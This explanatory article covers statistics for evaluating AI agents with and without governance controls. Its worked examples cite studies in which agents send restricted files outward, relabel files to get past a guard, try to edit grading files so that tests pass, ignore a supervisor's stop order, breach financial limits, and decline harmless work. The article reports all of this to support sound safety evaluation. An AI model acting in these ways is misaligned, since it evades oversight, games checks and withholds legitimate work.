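# Statistical significance, error bars and hypothesis tests for comparing AI systems with and without governance controls

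## From a raw difference to a causal claim

AI researchers often test a safeguard by running a system with and without it and comparing how often the system does something forbidden. Most of the systems in this literature are agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions one after another, such as sending an email or editing a file, and other software carries them out. A governance control is any rule, monitor, gate or sanction added to such a system to limit harmful or forbidden behaviour. The system with the control is called the governed condition, and the same system without it is the ungoverned condition, which serves as the comparison group. Researchers compare the two conditions on a safety metric, most often a violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the system breaks a rule. A run is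 one attempt at one task.

The simplest control is a rule in the agent's instructions. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a confidential file and a choice of two specialists to work on it. One was in the agent's own organisation, and the other was better but outside it, and the agent was not normally allowed to send the file there. With no rule in its instructions, the agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes (12.0%). A short statement of the rule reduced that to 27 episodes, and a detailed statement reduced it to none. Other controls work from outside the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that learns from past runs to predict when an agent is likely to behave unsafely and issues a warning. It cut unsafe behaviour by 65% in tests on household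 agents. A control can also be a power given to the agents themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a common resource and, in the governed condition, can pass laws about it. The ungoverned agents play the same game and can talk to one another just as freely, but they cannot pass laws.

An invented example will carry the arithmetic from here on. An agent attempts the same 200 tasks in each condition, one run per task. It commits 24 violations ungoverned (12%) and 12 governed (6%). Because the tasks are the same, the two runs of each task can sit side by side:

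| | Governed run violates | Governed run complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ungoverned run violates** | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| **Ungoverned run complies** | 3 | 173 | 176 |
| **Total** | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The violation rate halved, falling by 6 percentage points. The whole fall comes from the 18 tasks on which the two runs differed. Only the ungoverned run violated on 15 of them, and only the governed run on the other 3, a net reduction of 12 violations in 200 tasks. We can't tell from the table whether the control caused those 3 violations or the agent simply behaved differently on a second try.

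### Samples, random error and bias

A study like this is usually meant to teach us about a population, meaning all the cases the conclusion should cover, such as every task of this sort that the agent will meet at work. The 200 tasks in the table are a sample from that population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard sets of test items on which researchers compare models, whose items stand in for a much larger set of possible items. Few benchmark builders choose items in a way that makes it easy to reason from the sample to the larger set. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper examined, only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was already available.

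Some researchers do not generalize from their sample to a population. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, gives no error bars for individual models, on the grounds that its percentages are exact measurements on a fixed set of 684 safety-critical moments. That is correct if the claim covers only the answers recorded at those moments. But a claim about how the agents would behave on other phones and other days is about a population, and the 684 moments are only a sample from it.

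What a study observes can differ from the truth about the population in two ways:

observed difference = true difference + bias + random error

Random error varies when researchers repeat a study with fresh tasks and fresh runs, sometimes raising the result and sometimes lowering it, and it shrinks as the study grows. Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time. Suppose the control in the invented example has no effect on violations, so the agent commits 24 in both conditions. But the control also makes the agent attach a note citing company policy to its work, and the scorer misses half of the violations that carry such a note. The scorer will then count 24 violations without the control and 12 with it. With 20,000 tasks, it will count about 2,400 and 1,200, and the extra data will make the false result look more certain.

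Random error in these studies has several sources, the most obvious being the choice of tasks. Another is the model, which picks each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature", the parameter that governs this randomness, to zero should remove it but does not in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that the success rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Two runs of the same task tend to diverge within the first few percent of the text and then develop different strategies. The environment also varies, since a web service can time out in one run and respond in the next, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware as a further source.

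The scorer can also add noise. Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of the system under test, and its answers can vary when it grades the same output again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 55.3% of the variance in a judge's single scores to real differences between questions and 44.7% to noise within a question.

More data fixes only part of this problem. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), variation from test items, prompt wording and repeated runs averages out as a study adds more of each, but the effects of the model, temperature and scoring method remain unless the study varies those too. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between conversations were the largest source of variance in individual observations on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots.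 Those differences average out over many conversations, but a particular judge's harshness or leniency does not, so in the study's default set-up the judge accounted for over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score.

### The argument in six premises

Concluding that the control caused the violation rate to fall from 12% to 6% requires an argument, which most papers leave implicit. The argument is roughly as follows.

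1. The metric means the same thing in both conditions.
2. The difference is larger than chance readily produces.
3. The researchers counted their independent observations correctly.
4. They did not pick the result out of many.
5. The scoring was even-handed.
6. Nothing else differed between the conditions.

Conclusion: the control caused the difference.

This argument is not a proof, because a difference "larger than chance readily produces" can still occur by chance. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a control tested with a biased scorer may be excellent, but the study provides little evidence that it is.

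Abdullah X's experiment shows how the premise about the metric can fail. One of the controls was a guard, software that checked each action against the file's original permissions and refused the forbidden ones. No violation took effect in any of the 384 episodes with this guard, but the agent attempted a forbidden action in 51 of them, or 13%, close to the 12% violation rate with no control. The guard therefore looks perfect if a study counts completed violations, but the agent's behavior looks much the same as before if it counts attempts. Either count is reasonable, but a study that counted attempts in one condition and completed violations in the other would not produce a meaningful comparison.

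The usual tools for assessing chance are a p-value, which measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. Even without them, the invented data give reason for caution. If six of the fifteen tasks that favoured the control had gone the other way, the disagreements would have split nine to nine and both violation rates would have been 9%, so reversing six tasks out of 200 would remove the whole effect. The 6-point fall is also about as large as the widest spread that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between runs of an unchanged agent, though they measured success rates, and violation rates this low probably vary less.

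That reasoning treats the 200 tasks as 200 separate pieces of evidence. If they were 20 tasks, each repeated ten times with different names, there would be far fewer. Abdullah X's 384 episodes per condition are 96 scenarios, each run on four different models, and the main analysis accounts for the similarity between episodes that share a scenario. It is not known how often other researchers mistakenly treat related results as independent. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026), which studies one version of this mistake in comparisons between agents, states that it does not establish how common the mistake is and that finding out would take a systematic review.

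Another fault is picking one result out of many. A team that records ten metrics on four models has forty chances to find an improvement, and a few will turn up by luck. To guard against this, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* applies a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, to all six tests in its main comparison of governed and ungoverned agents. Abdullah X fixed the design and the analysis before looking at the results, which removes much of the same freedom to choose.

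It is hard to trust that scoring is even-handed when a machine does it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used an automated judge, only 14 (23%) checked it against human judgements. Those papers come from a neighbouring field, and people who test governance controls may check their judges more or less often. Abdullah X avoided the problem by using a deterministic program to decide what counted as a violation. This is possible for a precise rule such as "this file may not go to that organisation", but much harder for a rule such as "do not mislead the customer".

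The last premise rules out confounders, meaning anything other than the control that differs between the conditions and affects the metric. Configuration can be one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported tests in which one model's score on a single benchmark ranged from 74% to 80% depending on configuration, a 6-point spread with no governance control involved. The model may also change between conditions if researchers do the governed runs a month after the ungoverned ones and the provider has since put a newer model behind the same name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that providers do this silently.

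A careful team may well have held everything else constant between its two conditions, but published reports seldom let anyone outside the team confirm it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public reports and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings a reader would need to rerun the test. In a pilot with a single auditor, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that none of eight agent benchmark papers fully specified the software environment of its tests.

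### How often researchers check for chance

Of the six premises, the one about chance has the best-known tools for testing it, and researchers' neglect of it is the best documented. The main source on this neglect is a November 2025 review by Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed these to 445 that introduced an LLM benchmark, and had 29 expert reviewers answer a fixed list of questions about each. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

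The figure is less precise than it looks. A second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, and agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. None of the papers is more recent than 2024. They are also benchmark papers, which mostly compare one model with another, so they are only indirect evidence about studies that compare a system with and without a control.

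Newer counts do not suggest that much has changed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% used pass/fail rates as their main or only metric, typically with no confidence interval, and 94% acknowledged uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer. For agents, *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report scores without formal intervals or tests, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) observes that many agent benchmarks rely on a single run. In September 2026, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* still cited the 16% figure for the state of practice.

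In work closer to governance controls, Dantas and colleagues used a scale from medicine to grade the evidence for nine principal claims about making agents safe. Seven claims got the lowest grade, and each rested on one or two studies in narrow settings. The grades reflect more than missing error bars, but they are the closest thing to an overall assessment of this literature.

Reporting habits can change, as they have in graph machine learning, which applies AI to networks of connected items. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the share of papers in the field giving standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Readers learn less from a standard deviation than from a hypothesis test, but they can at least see how much the results vary.

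### When the difference is large

A significance test can seem unnecessary when the effect is large, such as a drop in violations from 46 in 384 episodes to none.

Readers can usually rule out chance without a formal test when the difference in counts is large. If violations fall from 46 to zero, a test would only confirm what a reader can see. A fall from 12% to 6% on 50 tasks is a fall from six violations to three, which is too few to support a strong conclusion.

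But ruling out chance addresses only premise 2, not the other five. In Abdullah X's results, the detailed written rule produced no violations in 384 episodes, while a guard that checked the file's current label let through 22. Abdullah X does not conclude that written rules work better than enforcement by software, because the two conditions also differed in what the agent knew. Under the detailed rule, the agent was told that relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, while the guard relied on the label. All 22 violations came from scenarios in which the agent could alter the file so that its label became permissive, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, committed 18 of them. The guard described earlier, which checked the file's original permissions instead, let through none. The 22-to-0 gap is therefore real, but it is mostly due to the guard checking the wrong thing.

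Scoring can also produce a large difference that isn't real. Arawjo demonstrates a case in which researchers do nearly everything right: they combine several LLM judges, keep a separate validation set and have two people score a random subset. The combined judge reaches what the field conventionally calls "substantial agreement" with the human raters, yet the resulting comparison looks highly significant and is entirely false. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of such false findings was greatest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, which is when a researcher would feel safest skipping the correction.

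## What exactly is being estimated

Researchers who write down what they want to learn make it easier to check the assumption that the metric means the same thing in both conditions. The estimand is the quantity they want to learn, and the estimate is the number they compute from their data. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a full definition of an estimand names the population, the treatment, the comparison group, the outcome and any variables on which the result is conditional. Researchers should settle this definition before they collect data, so that they can't pick the most favourable quantity afterwards.

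In the invented example, the estimand might be defined as the share of runs with at least one violation when the agent has no control, minus the share when it has one, among all tasks of the kind the agent will meet at work. Almost every part of this definition could be different, because "a dataset does not determine its own estimand", as the textbook *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it. The researchers could count attempts instead of completed actions, count every violation instead of every run that contains one, or limit the claim to the 200 tasks they used.

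*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for the mistake of asking about one estimand and reporting a number that belongs to another, and warns that AI systems are prone to it when they analyse data. For example, an AI system asked whether a treatment reduces deaths may fit a model that predicts deaths and report how much weight the model gives to the treatment. People who study governance controls can make the same kind of mistake.

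### Differences and ratios

Even after everyone agrees on the population and the outcome, there is more than one way to compare two rates. In the invented example:

risk difference = 12% − 6% = 6 percentage points

risk ratio = 6% ÷ 12% = 0.5

So "violations fell by six percentage points" and "violations halved" are both true. The risk difference gives the number of violations prevented, here 6 per 100 tasks, or about one for every 17. The ratio alone doesn't give that number, since a control that reduces violations from 2 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000 also halves them. A company might reasonably decide that preventing one violation per 10,000 tasks isn't worth the delay and expense.

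The risk difference may not carry over to a new setting. If the agent breaks the rules on only 2% of tasks in another department, no control can lower that by 6 percentage points. The ratio may not carry over either, so a control that halved violations in the original tasks won't necessarily reduce 2% to 1%. Suppose the control works by blocking forbidden emails, and half of the violations in the original tasks were emails. In a department where nearly all violations are file deletions, the same control would prevent almost none of them.

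Ratios also depend on whether one counts failures or successes. Violations halved in the example, but compliance rose from 88% to 94%, a ratio of only 1.07. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) divides agents' compliance rate under rising performance targets by the same agents' rate under fixed targets. One model managing a portfolio violated its limits 66.7% of the time under rising targets and never under fixed ones, which gives a ratio of 0.333. A ratio of violation rates would have required dividing by zero. But the compliance ratio is insensitive when violations are rare. If they rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio is still 0.99.

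*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. It studies a model that decides banking cases and can defer difficult ones to a human. With only a written policy, 27.3% of the model's deferrals were "vacuous", meaning that they told the human reviewer almost nothing useful. With added software controls, 7.4% were. The abstract calls this a 73% reduction. An appendix reports it as a difference of 19.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 51 points to a rise of 6. The interval is wide because the model rarely deferred under the written policy. Three vacuous deferrals out of eleven would give a rate of 27.3%, and the reported uncertainty is about what one would expect from so few deferrals.

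### The test set and the wider population

An estimand must also specify which tasks the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that most papers report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in a particular benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as AI 800-3. It covers 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages).

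The best estimate of both quantities is often nearly the same number, but the uncertainty is different. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the publication, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and not in generalized accuracy. The reason is easiest to see from a formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) ÷ number of tasks

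Scores vary between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and within a task because the same system can pass on one try and fail on the next. If the claim is about a wider population of tasks, both kinds of variance add to the uncertainty, because the researchers could have drawn an easier or harder set. If the claim is only about the tasks in the test, the variance between tasks does not add to the uncertainty. As *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) explains, a repeat of the study would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise.

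Miller works through a case in which the system's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. If researchers run every task ten times and average the results, the variance within a task shrinks to 1/60. For a claim about these tasks alone, the variance has fallen by a factor of ten. For a claim about the population of tasks, it has only fallen from 1/4 to 1/10, because the variance between tasks is still 1/12 and repeats don't show how the system does on tasks it wasn't given. The same logic applies when two systems attempt the same tasks, except that the relevant quantity is how much the gap between them varies from task to task. With enough repeats, researchers can be sure that one system is better on these tasks but still not know which is better in general.

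The balance between the two kinds of variance can differ even when average scores match. NIST describes two parts of BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One contains questions about simple tables of data, and the other contains questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Repeating the same questions would therefore steady the score more on the logic problems, while adding new questions would help more on the table problems. Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variance with generalized linear mixed models, which also estimate how difficult each question is.

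NIST lets the evaluator choose whether to estimate performance on the test set or on a wider population of tasks, and both have good uses. If an agent will only ever carry out 200 standard procedures, and researchers test it on all 200, the test set is the population. But a claim that a control will reduce violations on next month's tasks needs the generalized quantity. It also relies on the assumption that the test tasks are a random draw from the population, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Bean and colleagues found that only a minority of benchmark builders sample at random, so a confidence interval for the population often depends on an assumption that the test tasks don't meet.

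### Does a system at temperature zero have sampling error?

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate sampling error, because the choice of tasks is still random. A perfectly repeatable agent would reproduce the table of 200 tasks exactly, including the 18 on which the two conditions differ, so the 6-point reduction on those 200 tasks would be certain. Another 200 tasks from the same source might include 10 or 30 on which the conditions differ, and they might split less favourably. In practice agents also vary at temperature zero, as Bjarnason and colleagues showed, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) names rounding errors in the computation as one cause.

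Miller shows that lowering the temperature can increase the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if it would have done so 60% of the time before, and always gets it wrong if the figure was 40%. Half the scores are then 0 and half are 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4.

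With a single run per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperature zero and the normal temperature. At the normal temperature, 1/12 of variance comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from variation within them. Repeated runs would shrink the part within questions, but at temperature zero they don't reduce the variance, so the lowest variance the researcher can reach on a given number of questions triples.

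Changing the temperature can also change the estimand. In Miller's other example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, and the same model's average score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. This effect can also distort a comparison of governance controls. Suppose an agent faces a yes-or-no choice, and a control reduces its chance of choosing the forbidden option from 40% to 10%. At temperature zero, the agent would never choose that option in either condition, so the control would appear useless. If the control instead reduced the chance from 60% to 40%, violations at temperature zero would drop from 100% to 0%. Real agents make many choices in a run, so the distortion will rarely be this extreme. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the study is about the new temperature, and running each task several times to reduce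 noise.

### Effects that hold by construction

Some effects need no significance test because they follow from how the control works. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, gave small open-weight models buggy code to repair, along with a check that the repaired code had to pass. The agents could propose changes to any file, including the files that graded their work, which were off limits. In the governed condition, a gate worked out what each proposed change would actually affect and refused the forbidden ones. The researchers kept telling the agents that the check was still failing. Their results for one of the models, Mistral, depend heavily on the outcome one chooses:

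| Outcome | Ungoverned | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a forbidden change | 27% | 27% |
| Forbidden change takes effect | 27% | 0% |
| Tampering makes the check pass | 0% | 0% |

The rate of proposals is identical by design, because the researchers recorded proposals before they reached the gate. The zero in the middle row is, in the paper's words, "entailed by the gate rather than estimated". A p-value for the fall from 27% to zero would be pointless, because a working gate will give zero in ten runs or ten thousand. A single forbidden change that got through would mean that the gate was faulty. The bottom row shows no benefit, because these models were too poor at cheating to gain from it even when nothing stopped them.

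The 27% does need estimating, and it depends on the mix of tasks. On the kinds of task the models could solve honestly, they rarely or never touched the grading files. On the hardest kind for each model, they tried to in all 12 runs. A test with more hard tasks would therefore show a larger benefit from the same gate. A more capable or better-behaved model could reduce the benefit to zero. In a separate test in the paper, where models chose between permitted and forbidden actions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never chose a forbidden one, even with no governance instructions.

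The guarantee also covers only the effects that the gate can detect. Qin and colleagues make it conditional on a sound method of working out what an action will do, and they don't claim to have one for every possible action. An agent can also cause harm through actions that the gate permits. For example, an agent that can't edit the test could write code that returns the expected answers, and the gate would allow this as an ordinary code change. An experiment could measure whether agents do this more often when a gate stops them from editing the test.

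A study can also estimate whether refusals teach an agent to stop making forbidden proposals. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving models a general rule derived from earlier refusals. Forbidden proposals on new tasks fell from 34% to zero with Mistral and by smaller amounts with two other models, but there were only seven new tasks.

A gate can also make an agent less useful. The evidence on this is mildly encouraging but limited. On one kind of task, the other model, Qwen, reached a legitimate repair in 12 of 12 governed runs and 9 of 12 ungoverned ones. On each model's hardest kind of task, neither condition produced a legitimate repair in 12 runs.

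Only part of the effect in the banking study holds by construction. Under the written policy, the model itself decided all 300 cases in the main comparison. In the governed condition, fixed rules decided about a third of them, and other software checked the model's reasoning on the rest. The researchers scored the model's deferrals with a checklist that rewards specific details and explanations. They automatically gave perfect scores to deferrals produced by the fixed rules, without applying the checklist, on the grounds that the template for those deferrals always cites the exact figures and thresholds behind the decision.

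The model's own deferrals in the governed condition were vacuous about 41% of the time, which is no better than the 27.3% under the written policy. The overall figure of 7.4% is low because most deferrals no longer came from the model. If the template deferrals count as never vacuous and the model's are vacuous 41% of the time, the model must have written only about 18% of them. (The rise from 27% to 41% doesn't show that the controls made the model worse, since few deferrals lie behind either number and the fixed rules had already taken the clear-cut cases.)

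Whether the control worked therefore depends on the estimand. With the control, a human reviewer who opens a random deferral is more likely to find something useful in it, assuming the templates are as helpful as their automatic scores imply. But in these data the control does not make the model explain itself better. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González acknowledge this and attribute the gain to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model. Part of the rise in decision accuracy, from 42% to 91%, may also come from how the researchers determined the correct answers. They used rules about risk scores, regulatory flags and missing information, and the software that decided a third of the cases applies rules about the same things.

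### Composite scores

When researchers combine many measurements into one score, it is harder to see which results hold by construction. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, an overlapping team (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four simulated robot planners on 125 household scenarios. Their GovScore is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1, that cover whether the robot uses only the abilities it is permitted to use, how it recovers from faults, how it handles software upgrades, and whether people can override it and reconstruct what it did. The governed planner scored 0.944 and the three others scored between 0.577 and 0.723.

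One of the three is the same planner without its governance filter, so that pair is the closest to a comparison with and without a control:

| Component | Without filter | With filter | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of abilities | 0.593 | 0.972 | 0.095 |
| Recovery | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Upgrades | 0.325 | 0.830 | 0.126 |
| Accountability | 0.392 | 0.976 | 0.146 |
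| **GovScore** | 0.577 | 0.944 | 0.367 |

Accountability contributes the most, about 40% of the gap. But the filter includes a logger, and the planners without a filter keep no log of their decisions, so in the scenarios about forbidden abilities the governed planner scored 1 for log completeness and the other three scored 0. The unfiltered planner also detected no human overrides, because it had no means of detecting them. These differences are real, and someone buying a robot may care about them, but they mostly confirm that the filter contains the parts its designers put in. The share of actions that used a forbidden ability, which fell from 34% to zero in 25 scenarios, is much closer to what most people mean by safety.

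The researchers recalculated the GovScore with three sets of weights, and the four planners stayed in the same order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the weights, but the score's components may still favour systems with a governance layer. The researchers concede that this criticism is "partly correct" and say that nobody has yet shown that a high GovScore predicts better results in real use.

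The GovScore leaves out task success, which fell from 89.6% to 69.6% when the planner had the filter. Nearly half of this 20-point drop comes from the 25 scenarios in which a human supervisor intervenes, for example by ordering the robot to stop. The unfiltered planner ignored the supervisor and completed every task, while the filtered planner complied and completed 52%. The supervisor probably wanted at least some of the other tasks left unfinished. A better measure of usefulness would count a task as a success only if the robot should have finished it and did.

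### Which runs count

A rate also needs a denominator, which a control can change. The simplest case is a rate per action. In one of EmbodiedGovBench's worked examples, a kitchen robot opens a restricted cabinet once in four actions, an unauthorized rate of 25%. If a control made the robot take four extra harmless steps, the rate would drop to 12.5% even though the robot still opened the cabinet.

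The vacuous-deferral rate has the same weakness. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González illustrate their method with 15 deferrals. The model wrote 7, of which 3 were vacuous, and fixed rules produced the other 8 from templates. The rate is 43% (3 out of 7) for the model's deferrals alone and 20% (3 out of 15) for all of them. Including the templated deferrals more than halves the rate without improving anything the model wrote.

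Runs in which the agent does nothing are the hardest to score. Ling and colleagues leave them out of the violation rate, because they don't want to credit an agent with compliance when it hasn't acted, and report their share separately. When users asked GLM-5 to set wages below the legal minimum, for example, it took no action in 71% of runs. Its violation rate was 57% with those runs left out, 17% if they count as compliant and 88% if they count as violations. Since the request was illegal, one could argue that doing nothing was the right response and that 17% is the fairest figure. If the agent had legitimate work to do, doing nothing would be a failure, but of a different kind from a violation.

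In a comparison, leaving out these runs causes bias if the governed agent declines more often, because the two rates then describe different sets of tasks. The invented example can show this in both directions. Suppose the governed agent declined 20 of the 200 tasks, including 12 on which the ungoverned agent broke the rules. Or suppose it declined 100 harmless tasks, on which the ungoverned agent had complied. Both stories fit the original table of 24 and 12 violations, if a declined task counts as compliant:

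| Violation rate, ungoverned → governed | Governed agent declines 20 risky tasks | Governed agent declines 100 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks | 12% → 6% | 12% → 6% |
| Tasks each agent acted on | 12% → 6.7% | 12% → 12% |
| Tasks both agents acted on | 6.7% → 6.7% | 24% → 12% |

If the agent declined the risky tasks, the control didn't make it more careful in the work it did. Each condition had 12 violations on the 180 tasks that both agents acted on, so the entire benefit came from declining. Leaving out the declined tasks still makes it look as if more careful conduct cut the violation rate from 12% to 6.7%. If the agent declined the harmless tasks instead, the control did halve violations on the work it attempted, and leaving out the declined tasks hides this completely. The agent also refused half its work for no reason, which none of these rates shows.

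The main comparison is safest when it counts all 200 tasks, because the control can't change which tasks are included. Trials of whether AI helps people face a similar problem when some participants never use the AI they were offered. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both the effect of offering the AI, measured across all participants, and the effect on those who used it. The equivalent for a governance control is to report, for each condition, how many of the 200 tasks ended in a violation, how many the agent completed within the rules, and how many it declined or failed to finish.

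## Error bars: standard errors and confidence intervals

In the invented example, the control appears to lower the violation rate by 6 percentage points. A different set of 200 tasks would almost certainly give a different number, so researchers need to report how far their estimate might be from the truth. They usually do this with an error bar, a line extending above and below a result on a chart, or with a "±" after a number in a table.

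### What an error bar can mean

An error bar may show any of three quantities. The standard deviation describes how much individual observations vary. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the two violation rates in the example, the bars look very different:

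| Bar | Ungoverned (12%) | Governed (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation of a single run | −20.5% to 44.5% | −17.7% to 29.7% |
| ± 1 standard error | 9.7% to 14.3% | 4.3% to 7.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 7.5% to 16.5% | 2.7% to 9.3% |

The top row doesn't help someone who wants to know the violation rate, which can't be negative. Each run either contains a violation or doesn't, so individual runs vary a lot, and adding more runs doesn't change that. Some researchers instead run the whole test several times and report the standard deviation of the scores. This is more useful, but it measures how much the score varies from one pass to the next. The standard error of the average over five passes is smaller by a factor of √5, and even that doesn't account for the chance that other tasks would have been easier or harder.

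Readers often have to guess what an error bar shows. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) reviews some recent charts and tables. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. The data company Scale AI put an unexplained "±" after its averages. Anthropic said that its bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but not whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. The only 95% intervals Arawjo found were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The difference matters because a bar of one standard error each way captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as near certainty.

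### The standard error of a rate and of a difference

The standard error of a violation rate takes only a few lines to derive. Score a run as 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true violation rate, which is also the average score. A run with a violation is 1 − p above the average, and this happens with probability p. A run without one is p below the average, with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance:

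variance of one run = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If n runs are independent, their variances add up, so the total number of violations has variance n × p(1 − p). To get from the number to the rate we divide by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error of a rate = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Because p is unknown, researchers use the observed rate instead. This gives a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200), or 2.30 percentage points, for the ungoverned rate and 1.68 points for the governed rate.

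Because n is under a square root, it takes four times as many runs to halve the standard error. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. The 90 cases that came from Claude, a quarter of the total, had a similar rate (3 failures, or 3.3%), but the interval was about twice as wide, from 0.7% to 9.4%.

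The formula works only for yes-or-no outcomes. For graded scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the yes-or-no formula for fractional scores as well, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

A difference between two independent rates is less certain than either rate alone. The variances add even though we subtract the rates, because an error in one is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it:

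standard error of a difference = √(2.30² + 1.68²) = 2.85 percentage points

This treats the two conditions as if each had its own 200 tasks, but they share the same tasks, which a paired analysis can take into account.

Getting from a standard error to an interval requires the central limit theorem. It states that the average of a large number of independent observations approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the individual observations look like. On a bell curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so:

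95% confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error = 6 ± 5.6 = 0.4 to 11.6 percentage points

The interval only just excludes zero, and it is very wide for anyone deciding whether to use the control. It ranges from one violation prevented in about every 240 tasks to one in about every 9.

The risk ratio of 0.5 needs a different calculation, because ratios are lopsided. A ratio can't go below 0 but can go as high as you like, so researchers work with its logarithm, for which halving and doubling are equally far from "no change". With 12 governed and 24 ungoverned violations, the standard error is approximately:

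standard error of the log ratio = √(1/12 − 1/200 + 1/24 − 1/200) = 0.339

Taking the logarithm of 0.5, adding and subtracting 1.96 times this standard error, and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.97. A team reporting that violations halved therefore has data compatible with a fall of anywhere from 3% to 74%.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true reduction. If 1,000 teams each tested fresh tasks and calculated an interval in this way, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true reduction. No team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

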